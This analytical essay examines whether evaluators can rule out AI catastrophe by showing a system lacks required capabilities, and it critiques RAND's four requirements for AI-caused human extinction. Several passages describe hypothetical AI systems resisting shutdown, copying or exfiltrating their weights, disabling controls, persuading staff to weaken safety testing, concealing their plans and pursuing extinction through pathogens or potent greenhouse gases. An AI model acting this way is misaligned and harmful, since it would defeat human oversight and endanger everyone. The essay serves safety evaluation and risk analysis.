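Arbital's article makes the fairly modest proposal that we give every superintelligence at least a one-in-three probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports whether standard set theory proves a given statement. That probability would be enough to stop a careful evaluator from clearing a system. But it is a proposed estimate rather than a measurement, and an uncontainable system might still have no working route to a particular catastrophe. The article also gives an example of a physical connection that seems useless. The gravity of a pebble thrown on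 Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but an AI presumably could not isolate any effect of that pull that it could control.

### The air conditioner

An agent is *strongly uncontainable* if it can use facts we don't know to form strategies that we would not recognise as working, even if we saw them beforehand. Yudkowsky explains this with a thought experiment.

If you asked someone in the 11th century how people might cool their houses a thousand years later, they would understand the problem and might offer clever solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They could also see why running cold river water over surfaces near the house would help. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas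 relates to its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Even if they drew the exact design by chance, they wouldn't know it solved the problem.

The example separates three grades of unforeseen route.

| Grade | Example | What the observer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| We did not predict it | Someone has not thought of using river water, but agrees that it would work as soon as they hear the idea | The idea |
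| We would not recognise it if shown it | An 11th-century observer sees the sketch of the air conditioner | The facts that explain why it works |
| We could not understand it even when told why it works | Someone tries to explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee | The ability to understand the explanation |

A larger or more imaginative red team can find more routes of the first grade. It may reject a route of the second grade as nonsense, even when given a complete description, unless it also gets the missing facts. No explanation would help with a route of the third grade, although observers could still notice its effects, just as the chimpanzee can feel the room getting colder.

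The atomic bomb is a real example of the second grade. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons would find it implausible that two inert pieces of material, each small enough for one person to carry safely, could destroy a city when brought together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, knew of the project and still predicted, as "an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off. Other people at the time understood the bomb, so the case shows only that a technically trained reviewer can misjudge a plan.

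It is an open question whether any useful strategies belong to the third grade for humans. Unlike chimpanzees, humans can follow long explanations and use writing and computers to help. The objection doesn't depend on the answer, because routes of the second grade would be enough to defeat a red team.

Strong uncontainability also threatens some claims about requirements. Suppose medieval builders had tried to say what every method of cooling a house requires, instead of listing the methods. They might have said that each needs something colder than the house, such as river water, ice or night air. An air conditioner breaks that rule because it can move heat from a room into hotter air outside. But the builders would have been right to say that someone must obtain and assemble materials. Both claims would have seemed obvious, and the builders would have had no easy way to tell which one depended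 on physics they did not know.

### What known science rules out

Strong uncontainability can't hold in every domain, since no amount of intelligence lets a player beat a competent opponent within the rules of tic-tac-toe. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's arguments for and against expecting it in other domains.

One argument for this objection is that some domains are complicated and partly unknown, such as human psychology, which people have already exploited in ways that seemed very surprising. The other is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, even though people in both centuries belonged to the same species, and we have no special reason to think that ours is the first generation to have found the true laws of the universe.

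But we know the rules of some domains very well. Chemists have observed chemical reactions precisely and understand the molecular dynamics behind them, so we can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold using non-radioactive chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, is also weak evidence against surprises such as faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

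The argument from chemistry is strong, but it rules out only one method of getting gold. An agent could still buy it, steal it or persuade someone to hand it over. Evaluators define catastrophes by their outcomes, so they would have to show that known science blocks every method of causing them. The Fermi paradox is even less useful, because it bears mostly on discoveries that would let a civilisation spread through space. A new pathogen or a new way of manipulating people would require no change to known physics and would leave no trace visible from another star.

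How much surprise people expect may depend on their training. Nielsen suspects that many economists are unconvinced by the risk because they have less feeling than physicists and chemists for how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics and scarcity. Both kinds of knowledge matter, because a planner might find a new physical effect and still be unable to get the equipment to use it.

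### Ignorance and the burden of proof

The objection can look like an argument from ignorance. Evaluators can't rule out an unforeseen route, but that does not show that one exists. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They use the example against claims that friendly AI systems might be hiding malicious motives, but the same reasoning applies to hidden routes.

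In a safety case, developers have to prove that their system is safe, so a critic can object by pointing to a gap in their argument. The critic needs evidence to go further and claim that the system has a route to catastrophe.

However, the burden of proof alone isn't enough to support the objection. If the mere possibility of an unknown route were enough, nobody could declare even a pocket calculator safe, though we trust calculators because they don't plan and can affect very little. An unknown route becomes a serious reason for doubt when evaluators have evidence that a system plans better than they do and can act in a rich domain. The size of the doubt still matters, because a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-billion chance call for different decisions.

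### Whether evidence could count against the objection

Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and no testable predictions about earlier ones. They compare the book's method to theology. Their main target is again the book's account of AI motives, but claims about unforeseen routes are open to the same criticism. If a red team searches for a year and finds nothing, a defender of the objection can always reply that the route is one the team could not recognise.

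A single example of an overlooked route would prove the objection and refute the evaluators' claim that no such route exists. A limited search that finds nothing can't disprove the objection or prove the evaluators' claim. The evaluators' claim is therefore more falsifiable, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true, and if a system refuted it by carrying out an unforeseen route, we would find out too late.

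A commenter on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that they accept only empirical evidence. But they ask only for a theory that has some evidence behind it, and don't need to see a rogue superintelligence before they believe in one.

The objection can meet this standard if its defenders use it to predict how existing systems behave. Systems that search better than their evaluators should often find solutions the evaluators did not list. If premise 5 is also right, some of those solutions should work without something the evaluators thought essential. We can test both predictions against the surprising solutions that existing systems have found. If nearly all of them used only capabilities the evaluators had already listed, that would be evidence against premise 5 but not against premise 2.

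Another dispute is whether results from weaker systems would carry over to much stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare systems at this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but could not easily take over the world. Evaluators would then have time to notice unforeseen routes and adjust. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI system that people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect such an abrupt change. If the change is gradual, we can learn more about premise 5 from tests on today's systems than they allow.

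### Chess as a model of the world

Stockfish's victory is easy to predict partly because the rules of chess are fixed, both players see the whole board, and engines have a long record of beating people. In a real conflict, a planner would often have to act on incomplete information, and it might need slow experiments to learn whether its plan would work. It would also face opponents who could change the rules.

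Kraus presses this point against the book's story of Sable, an AI that gets past one obstacle after another. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power and that success at each obstacle is far from guaranteed. Tighter security at an AI company might stop the system from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biology laboratories might stop it from starting a pandemic. Adler reports a similar doubt from the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee fully expects an AI system to escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet and cause significant damage, but he doubts that its intelligence would make enough difference for it to cause human extinction.

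Defenders of the objection can reply that an open world gives the planner more options than a chessboard does, as Arbital's list of ways to cheat at chess suggests. Quirk also notes that a superintelligence would have many separate routes to victory and would need only one to succeed. This weakens Kraus's argument about obstacles but doesn't defeat it, because a failed attempt could alert people and make the next one harder, and several routes could depend on getting past the same obstacle.

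A planner also doesn't always need to forecast events far in advance. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that fusion reactors use very fast but not very smart control systems to contain chaotic plasmas. Another reader agreed, but thought that Yudkowsky and others overstate what intelligence alone can achieve.

Because the world is so open, a planner has more routes to consider than in any game, which makes premise 2 more plausible. But the planner can also be less sure that a given route will work, which makes premise 3 less certain. The chess comparison also depends on both sides starting with equal pieces, and a system that lacks important capabilities might be more like a strong player who starts without a queen.

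### Asking for one concrete route

A sceptic may reasonably ask for a single example of a route that evaluators have missed. Nielsen thinks it is fair to demand a detailed argument for a claimed threat. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they made detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how this would lead to an explosion.

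But Nielsen also describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make this demand hard to satisfy for superintelligence:

- Any route that people can now describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence to discover.
- A sufficiently strong argument for the danger would probably lead people to act in ways that avert it.
- The most direct way to make the argument is to describe a convincing path to extinction, and most people are wisely reluctant to develop or share one.

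As soon as someone describes a route missing from a capability list, evaluators can add it, and it is no longer an example of a route that people cannot foresee. We would therefore expect to have no examples whether or not such routes exist, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a concrete scenario in which an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic self-replicating factories. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the technologies in the later part of the story as "best guesses" about what is possible near the limits of physics. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a supplement to the book, uses living organisms as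 evidence that very small machines can do remarkable things. Kraus finds several of the story's social assumptions implausible, such as that nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Quirk worries that readers who pick holes in the story will think they have refuted the book. The scenario at best illustrates premise 3, and refuting it would rule out only one route.

The sceptic can more usefully ask for a route that avoids a particular requirement evaluators have proposed. Nielsen's first paradox doesn't prevent this, because a route that an ordinary person can describe is enough to refute a claim about all routes. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case made this kind of challenge when they looked for severe harms that needed no stealth. If many capable people try to get around a proposed requirement and fail, evaluators gain some reason to believe that every route needs it, though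 the evidence is weaker for routes that depend on facts nobody knows yet.

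## The reply that every route uses a finite set of abilities

People who defend capability lists can accept that a smarter planner will find routes nobody foresaw, and still reply that each of those routes uses a finite set of abilities. This reply has four versions:

- Any physical plan has a limited number of steps, so it uses a limited number of abilities.
- We know the basic moves a planner can make, even when we don't know the plan.
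- The goal itself makes some things necessary, such as energy or money.
- A system can act only through the channels it has, such as a text window or a network connection.

All four contain some truth, but to clear a system, an evaluator still has to show that the abilities it lacks close every route.

### Finite, but not known or few

A plan that takes a limited time has a limited number of steps, and each step uses a limited number of abilities, so every route uses finitely many abilities. That doesn't mean one finite list covers all the routes. Every book contains a finite number of different words, but nobody today can list all the words that future books will contain, because authors keep inventing new ones.

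Even a complete list could be too long to be useful. Suppose evaluators knew that 30 capabilities covered every route, and found that a system had 20 of them. They would still have to show that none of the more than one million combinations of those 20 leads to the catastrophe.

Using smaller units can make a list both short and complete. English books are written almost entirely with 26 letters, even when their authors invent new words. But anyone who can type can use all 26, so the list doesn't distinguish a novelist from anyone else who can type.

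### Known moves and unknown plans

In chess, every brilliant game consists of legal moves that a beginner could make. Taking away the queen removes some of those moves and weakens any player, however skilled. Chess players call this giving *odds*, and it lets us measure how much skill a missing piece can offset.

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur describes playing the engine Stockfish at various odds. The amateur's estimated rating was about 1100, and the account puts Stockfish's at about 3549. Grandmasters need at least 2500. With equal pieces, the rating formula gives the amateur one chance in 1.3 million of winning. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten.

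The amateur avoided blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale of piece values, the amateur starts with 39 points against 30. Trading all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50%. Smaller handicaps helped much less: the amateur needed about 50 games to get a first win at rook odds, and lost every game at knight odds.

A comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* suggests that Stockfish did badly because it plays as if its opponent will make no mistakes, so when it is far behind it gives up attacks that a human would probably fail to stop. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on training chess engines, reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) lists the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins,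 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters as the best earlier result in official knight-odds matches of the relevant length.

Developers then trained versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to play with missing pieces, and changed how it searches for moves. One of those changes added 150 rating points against humans online, according to *Search-contempt*. More searching helps these versions only up to a point, about 800 positions per move at queen odds. Beyond that, they start to play like ordinary engines and get worse at odds chess.

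The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, lost 14–2 to a version of Leela that started without a knight. He also lost a match in which Leela started without a rook, which surprised him because he had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025). Humans have done better in slower games. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* describes a knight-odds match that the former US champion Joel Benjamin won at 60, partly by steering the first two games into closed positions, which engines have long handled badly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) give further results.

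| What Leela played without | Human opponents | Speed | Leela's result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes per player) | Won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen, with the human missing a knight | Strong titled players | Blitz | Over 86% of the points after 300 games | Leela Chess Zero |
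| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drew the match | Kaufman |
| Knight | Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | Leela Chess Zero |

These results support the claim that missing pieces matter. With equal pieces, Leela would win almost every game against these opponents, but the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds at classical speed. Time also matters. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in the rook-odds blitz games and 2321 in the slow ones, though against different opponents. Even with plenty of time, nobody won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem with an accuracy score below 97%.

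The results should also worry anyone who would declare a system safe because it lacks an important ability. A player rated 1100 could easily beat Stockfish when it played without its queen. But according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a human now needs to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against its version trained to play without a queen. The speed of the games may explain some of that gap, but the legal moves and the missing piece were the same. An evaluator who had tested only Stockfish would have badly underestimated what an engine can do without a queen.

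Chess does have requirements in the strict sense. A lone king can never give check, so every route to checkmate needs at least one other piece. But this rules out only players who have nothing left but a king. A queen is not a requirement, because other pieces can give checkmate, and a pawn that crosses the board can become a queen.

It is less clear whether the real world has a known set of moves. In one sense it does for a language model, which builds its output from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments that we can list completely. But the rules of chess also determine exactly what each move does to the board. We have no such rules for what a paragraph will do to the person who reads it, or what a program will do on a network with undiscovered flaws.

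Evaluators can use larger units instead, such as finding software flaws or persuading strangers. Testing these abilities is more informative than a list of words, but no rulebook defines the full set, and new technology can add to it. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* acknowledges that secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the smarter side in a real conflict. But the human advantage could also be far larger than an extra queen, especially if people discovered a hostile AI system early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers.

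### What the goal requires

Some outcomes impose requirements on every route to them. Nothing a system does on Earth can affect Mars within the next two minutes, because even light takes about three minutes to reach it at its closest. Every physical plan also needs enough energy and matter.

For many catastrophes, though, the system doesn't have to supply the energy or matter itself. A pathogen multiplies using the bodies of the people it infects, and a nuclear warhead already contains the energy it will release. The physical requirement that energy come from somewhere rules out very little if other people have already stored it.

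Limits on time are often also limits on technology. Suppose a plan requires a millionfold increase in some kind of machinery, which takes about 20 doublings. If the amount of machinery doubles once a year, people have 20 years to notice. But some bacteria can double about every 20 minutes with enough food, and at that rate 20 doublings take less than seven hours. Since physics allows both speeds, an evaluator who relies on the 20 years needs evidence about what the system could build.

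Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown may look like better requirements, because they would help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012) makes a similar claim in *The superintelligent will*, which he calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help them achieve their final goals.

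If these arguments are right, we can predict some of what a system will probably try to do without knowing its final goal. But they don't show that every route to a particular catastrophe requires doing those things. Similarly, I can guess that you would like a car without knowing your plans, because a car is useful for most errands, but you could still do some of them on foot.

Avoiding shutdown is a good example. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which an AI system destroys itself so that a more capable system with the same goals can take control. A system also might not need to survive if it can cause irreversible harm in ten minutes and people take an hour to switch it off. Survival is closer to a requirement if the outcome involves AI systems staying beyond human control for years, although the survivor could be a copy or a different system.

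There are also many ways for a system to survive. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a system could copy itself, spread the copies over a wide area, or create other agents to pursue its goals. It also suggests that a criminal system might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. An evaluator who shows that a system can't copy itself has ruled out only one of these options.

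In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He supposes that a superintelligence's basic desires are chosen at random and asks what it would then be rational for it to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving its desires. These biases make such choices more likely without making them necessary. Gallow also points out that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. If we take unforeseen routes seriously, we have reason to be humble about its means as well.

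The convergence arguments give evaluators better reasons to raise an alarm than to clear a system. If a system is gathering money and resisting shutdown, evaluators have reason to worry whatever its final goal is. If it can do neither, they can rule out many routes, but they still need to consider harms that are quick or need few resources.

### What the system can reach

A system's position also limits it, because the first step of any plan must use a channel the system already has. This limit is often easier to check than a claim about all possible plans, since developers build most of the channels and can list them. Balesni and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an easy case, because we can conclude from its architecture and training data alone that it can't process audio.

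Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and its server's only outgoing connection carries at most 10 kilobytes per second. Sending the weights through it would take 100 million seconds, or just over three years. Compressing them would save some time, but the limit applies to any plan that sends them this way, including plans nobody has thought of. It doesn't apply if the model persuades a technician to copy the weights onto a disk, or causes harm without leaving the server.

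But a capable system may gain new channels, as Balesni and colleagues warned. In their threat scenarios, a system disables the controls on its behaviour, moves its weights to servers it controls, or persuades its company's leaders to weaken safety testing. In each case, it uses a channel its developers gave it to get access to something they had not given it.

A list of the channels a system starts with is therefore not enough. A text window connects the system to its readers, and through them to anything those readers can reach. If a reader runs a power station, the evaluator needs to know whether the system could persuade or trick that person into doing something dangerous. The system may also have channels that nobody meant to build, such as the transistors that Yudkowsky imagined a program using as a radio.

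Limits that developers impose from outside also support a different kind of safety argument, a control argument. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has to hold even if the system is running on unmonitored servers, where the slow connection would not protect anyone. GPT-2 would still be unable to process audio there, unless someone connected it to transcription software.

### The engineer's list

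We can test the reply by imagining a tenth-century engineer who must judge whether a visitor could cool a house in summer. The engineer has never heard of air conditioners, but the visitor may have brought one and a way to power it.

| Requirement on the engineer's list | Does every method need it? | How could the engineer test for it? | Who would meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to cold water or ice | No. An air conditioner needs neither | Look for a stream, a well or a store of ice | Some visitors |
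| Something colder than the room to carry the heat away | No. An air conditioner doesn't need this either | Feel the water, the ground and the night air | Most visitors |
| Some way to move heat out of the air in the room | Yes | Check each method the engineer knows | Anyone with a working method, known or unknown |
| The ability to arrange physical objects | Yes | Ask the visitor to move a chair | Almost everyone |

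"Access to cold water or ice" is concrete and easy to test, but wrong. If the visitor has neither, the engineer will conclude that the house must stay hot, even though the air conditioner can cool it.

The requirement "some way to move heat out" is correct, and new inventions won't change that. But the engineer can test for it only by checking known methods, such as diverting a stream or opening the shutters at night. The visitor could fail all these tests and still have an air conditioner in a crate. The engineer now needs a complete list of ways to meet the requirement, which is the same problem on a smaller scale.

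Listing the abilities that routes require, instead of the routes themselves, can still be progress if the list of abilities is easier to complete. An evaluator who can show that every route needs access to one particular lab could examine the ways into that lab instead of every possible plan. This wouldn't work for a problem like heat loss from a house, because heat can escape in many places.

The engineer could avoid the problem by asking the visitor to cool a house and watching what happens, but evaluators can't test for a catastrophe by letting an AI try to cause one.

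Knowing more physics would help, but perhaps less than we might expect. The least power needed to pump heat from a cooler room to hotter air outside is

minimum power = heat removed per second × (outside temperature − room temperature) / room temperature

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Suppose 3,000 watts of heat enter the house, the room is at 24°C and the air outside is at 36°C. The minimum is then 3,000 × 12/297, or about 121 watts. Real air conditioners need several times as much, but two people turning a crank could supply the minimum. The formula applies to every machine that pumps heat into the hotter air, including machines nobody has invented, and it would still rule out almost no visitors. It also doesn't apply to someone who cools the house with a cold stream.

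### The trade-off between certainty and testability

As evaluators make a requirement more abstract, they can be more confident that every route needs it. But the requirement usually becomes harder to measure, and more systems meet it. At the extreme, every route requires "the ability to cause the catastrophe", which is certainly true, but evaluators can't use it to decide what to test.

An inability argument based on a single required capability works only if every route needs that capability and the system lacks it. The invented numbers below show how making one of these conditions more likely can make the other less likely. The outcome is a catastrophe that an AI system causes by itself. The weak system is a chatbot that loses track of any task after a few steps, and the strong one is a capable general-purpose agent.

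| Requirement | Chance that every route needs it | Chance that the weak system lacks it | Chance that the strong system lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a Mechanical Turk account without help | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| Earn enough money online to support itself | 30% | 99% | 40% |
| Carry out a long plan without help | 90% | 99% | 2% |
| Influence anything outside its own computer | Nearly 100% | 5% | 0% |

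If the two chances are independent, their product is the chance that the requirement makes the system unable to cause the catastrophe. The best requirement for the weak system is carrying out a long plan, which gives 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. That is a substantial argument, though it might not be enough to clear the system. For the strong system, the same requirement gives only about 2%. Earning money online gives the strong system's highest figure, 12%, but that argument is weak because many routes might not need the money.

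Abstract requirements are therefore most useful for systems that lack some very broad ability. A system that can't follow a plan for more than a few steps will fail at many kinds of long plans, including ones its evaluators never imagined. For the same reason, Balesni and colleagues could treat the basic ability to reason about scheming as a requirement for harm through scheming. But in 2024 they already thought the most advanced systems were close to gaining that ability, although only in a form that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort.

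A system can also plan extremely well and still lack a broad ability. Stockfish plans better than any human on a chessboard, but it only produces chess moves and doesn't know enough about people or computer networks to choose a move for its effects outside the game. An evaluator can clear it without predicting its next move. A general-purpose agent that plans equally well, writes software and talks to people would meet almost every abstract requirement. To clear that agent, an evaluator would need to find a more specific ability that it lacks, and a good reason to believe that every route requires that ability.

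## A test case in RAND's four requirements for human extinction

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The paper names four things an AI system would need to kill everyone, and concludes that an attempt missing any of them would fail. This claim covers every route to extinction, including routes nobody has thought of. If it is true, an evaluator could rule out extinction by showing that a system lacks one of the four.

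### Three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer described the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out for an AI to kill them all with any tools it might have. They tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone.

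The RAND team defined extinction as the death of every human being, which excluded a global catastrophe or the collapse of society that left survivors. It examined whether an AI could cause extinction and set aside whether one would try. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures helped anyone make policy or reduce the risk.

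Vermeer chose these three threats because people commonly perceive them as existential risks. RAND (2024) assessed six global threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Apart from AI itself, the three in the 2025 report are the ones people could plausibly cause. They are a sensible place to start, but we can't tell from their familiarity whether a planner would have other options. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology in his article only as something other people fear.

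The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, Vermeer writes, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This argument applies however the AI gets the weapons. The team was more tentative about whether it could get them. According to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they judged that strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch, but that this could change if governments bring AI models into launch decisions or a system gains unauthorised access.

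Experts disagree about the effects of nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that in October 2026 a commission of experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet gave nuclear war "extinction potential" this century. The commission points out that the resulting famine would affect every region of the world. But such a famine could still leave survivors, so this evidence doesn't directly contradict Vermeer's.

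The team could not rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of 8.2 billion people, a pandemic would have to kill all but about one in two million. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they infected. The AI would have more trouble reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

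Climate change was the clearest threat. If an AI sped up ordinary global warming, people could move, if necessary to the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and they persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that an AI's role in bringing it about was unclear.

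Three scenarios could be enough to test the team's hypothesis, because one convincing scenario would refute it, and the team could look for one without a complete list. They may not be enough to show that every attempt needs the same four things, because a single route the team never considered could refute that claim.

### From three scenarios to every attempt

These are the four requirements, in the order Vermeer gives them:

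1. The system has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It can gain control of the key physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
4. It can keep operating without people to support it.

The report, as quoted in The Sociable, describes what an AI would need in the three scenarios. Vermeer's article goes further and concludes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail in its "extinction project", but it gives no separate argument for other kinds of attempts.

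Even two of the three scenarios don't clearly share all four requirements. The team also listed the minimum an AI would need for each scenario, and those lists differ.

| Overall requirement | On the list for pathogens? | On the list for greenhouse gases? |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Control of physical systems | Yes, through human help or capable robots | Yes, through large-scale chemical manufacturing |
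| Persuasion and concealment | No | Yes, for concealment |
| Operating without human support | Yes | No |

The overall list seems to combine the needs of different scenarios. A system that was bad at hiding its actions would lack something on the greenhouse gas list but could still have everything on the pathogen list. The team may have left some needs out of the shorter lists because those needs seemed obvious. For instance, getting people to help with a pathogen would usually take persuasion or deceit. But someone who wants to declare a system safe because it can't deceive people needs to show that it couldn't carry out the pathogen scenario either.

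The team also recognised that a capable adversary might combine methods. A pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if a second weapon could reach the survivors. A society that had already collapsed would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So a method that wouldn't cause extinction by itself can still be part of a route to it, and testing the three threats separately can't rule out their combinations.

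### Which requirements follow from the goal

*The objective.* Having a goal is not a capability, so this requirement can't be part of an inability argument, which has to hold whatever the system's goals are. A developer who relied on it would need evidence about those goals. The requirement is also somewhat at odds with the team's decision to ask only whether an AI could succeed.

Extinction doesn't require anyone to want it, although an attempt at extinction requires the objective by definition. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo within a century of settling on Mauritius, and nobody had set out to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI could likewise cause a catastrophe without hostile intent, for example because its developers specified its goal badly.

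RAND's team considered extinction by accident implausible in the scenarios they studied because an actor would have to overcome so many obstacles. That inference is reasonable for secretly manufacturing hundreds of megatons of gas, but it doesn't extend to a system that changes the environment on a large scale for some other purpose. Someone other than the AI could also supply the objective. The Los Angeles Times notes that humans oversee and carry out the attack in the report's pathogen scenario.

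*Control of physical systems.* Every route to extinction must have physical effects, so some version of this requirement follows from the goal. RAND's narrower version concerns the systems that create a particular threat, such as the missile launchers or chemical plants involved, so an evaluator must decide which threats to consider before testing for access to those systems. An AI might also act through people without controlling any machinery. If we widen the requirement to include acting through people, nearly every useful AI system meets it.

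*Persuasion and concealment.* According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, an extinction event, whatever its cause, would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to be too limited to prevent extinction.

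This last condition does follow from the goal, but hiding is only one way to meet it. People might see the threat but have too little time to respond, or lack the power to stop it. Concealment matters for the greenhouse gases because producing them would take a long time and governments could shut down the factories. It would matter much less for a system that nobody could shut down.

Of the four requirements, the ability to operate without human support is the most likely to follow from the goal of extinction itself. AI systems depend on people to run and repair power stations and data centres, so an AI that killed those people would soon stop working. Vermeer argues that it would still have more to do at that point, because some people would survive the initial collapse. If so, every route to extinction has a final stage that the AI must carry out without human help.

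But the argument assumes that the AI itself has to act during that stage. In the greenhouse gas scenario, the gases would stay in the atmosphere for centuries after every data centre had shut down. If enough had already been released, the AI would not have to survive. That may be why the minimum list for that scenario doesn't include operating without people. Ó hÉigeartaigh's condition about survivors also allows for a slow extinction, in which the remaining population is too small or too scattered to recover.

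A safer version of the requirement would require that either the AI or some process it has started can continue without human support. An evaluator could check whether an AI can run a data centre alone, but would need a list of possible processes to check whether any of them could continue without people.

The fourth requirement also depends heavily on the world outside the AI. An AI could become able to operate without people because companies had built more robots and automated more power stations, even if nobody had changed the AI itself. A separate RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An evaluation showing that a model depends on people would therefore need to be repeated as robots spread.

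### The Existential Risk Observatory's criticism

The Existential Risk Observatory published a reply the month after the report came out, objecting that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. In the Observatory's view, the team had tried to predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do. Yudkowsky called the difficulty of making such predictions Vingean unpredictability.

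This is a good objection to treating the four requirements as universal, but it weakens the rest of the report less. The calculations about warheads and warming don't depend on predicting an AI's choices, and the finding about greenhouse gases would hold even if an AI had better options.

The Observatory's second criticism is that RAND set the bar far too high by asking how an AI could kill everyone directly. People who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI might similarly need to defeat only enough resistance to take control. After that it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

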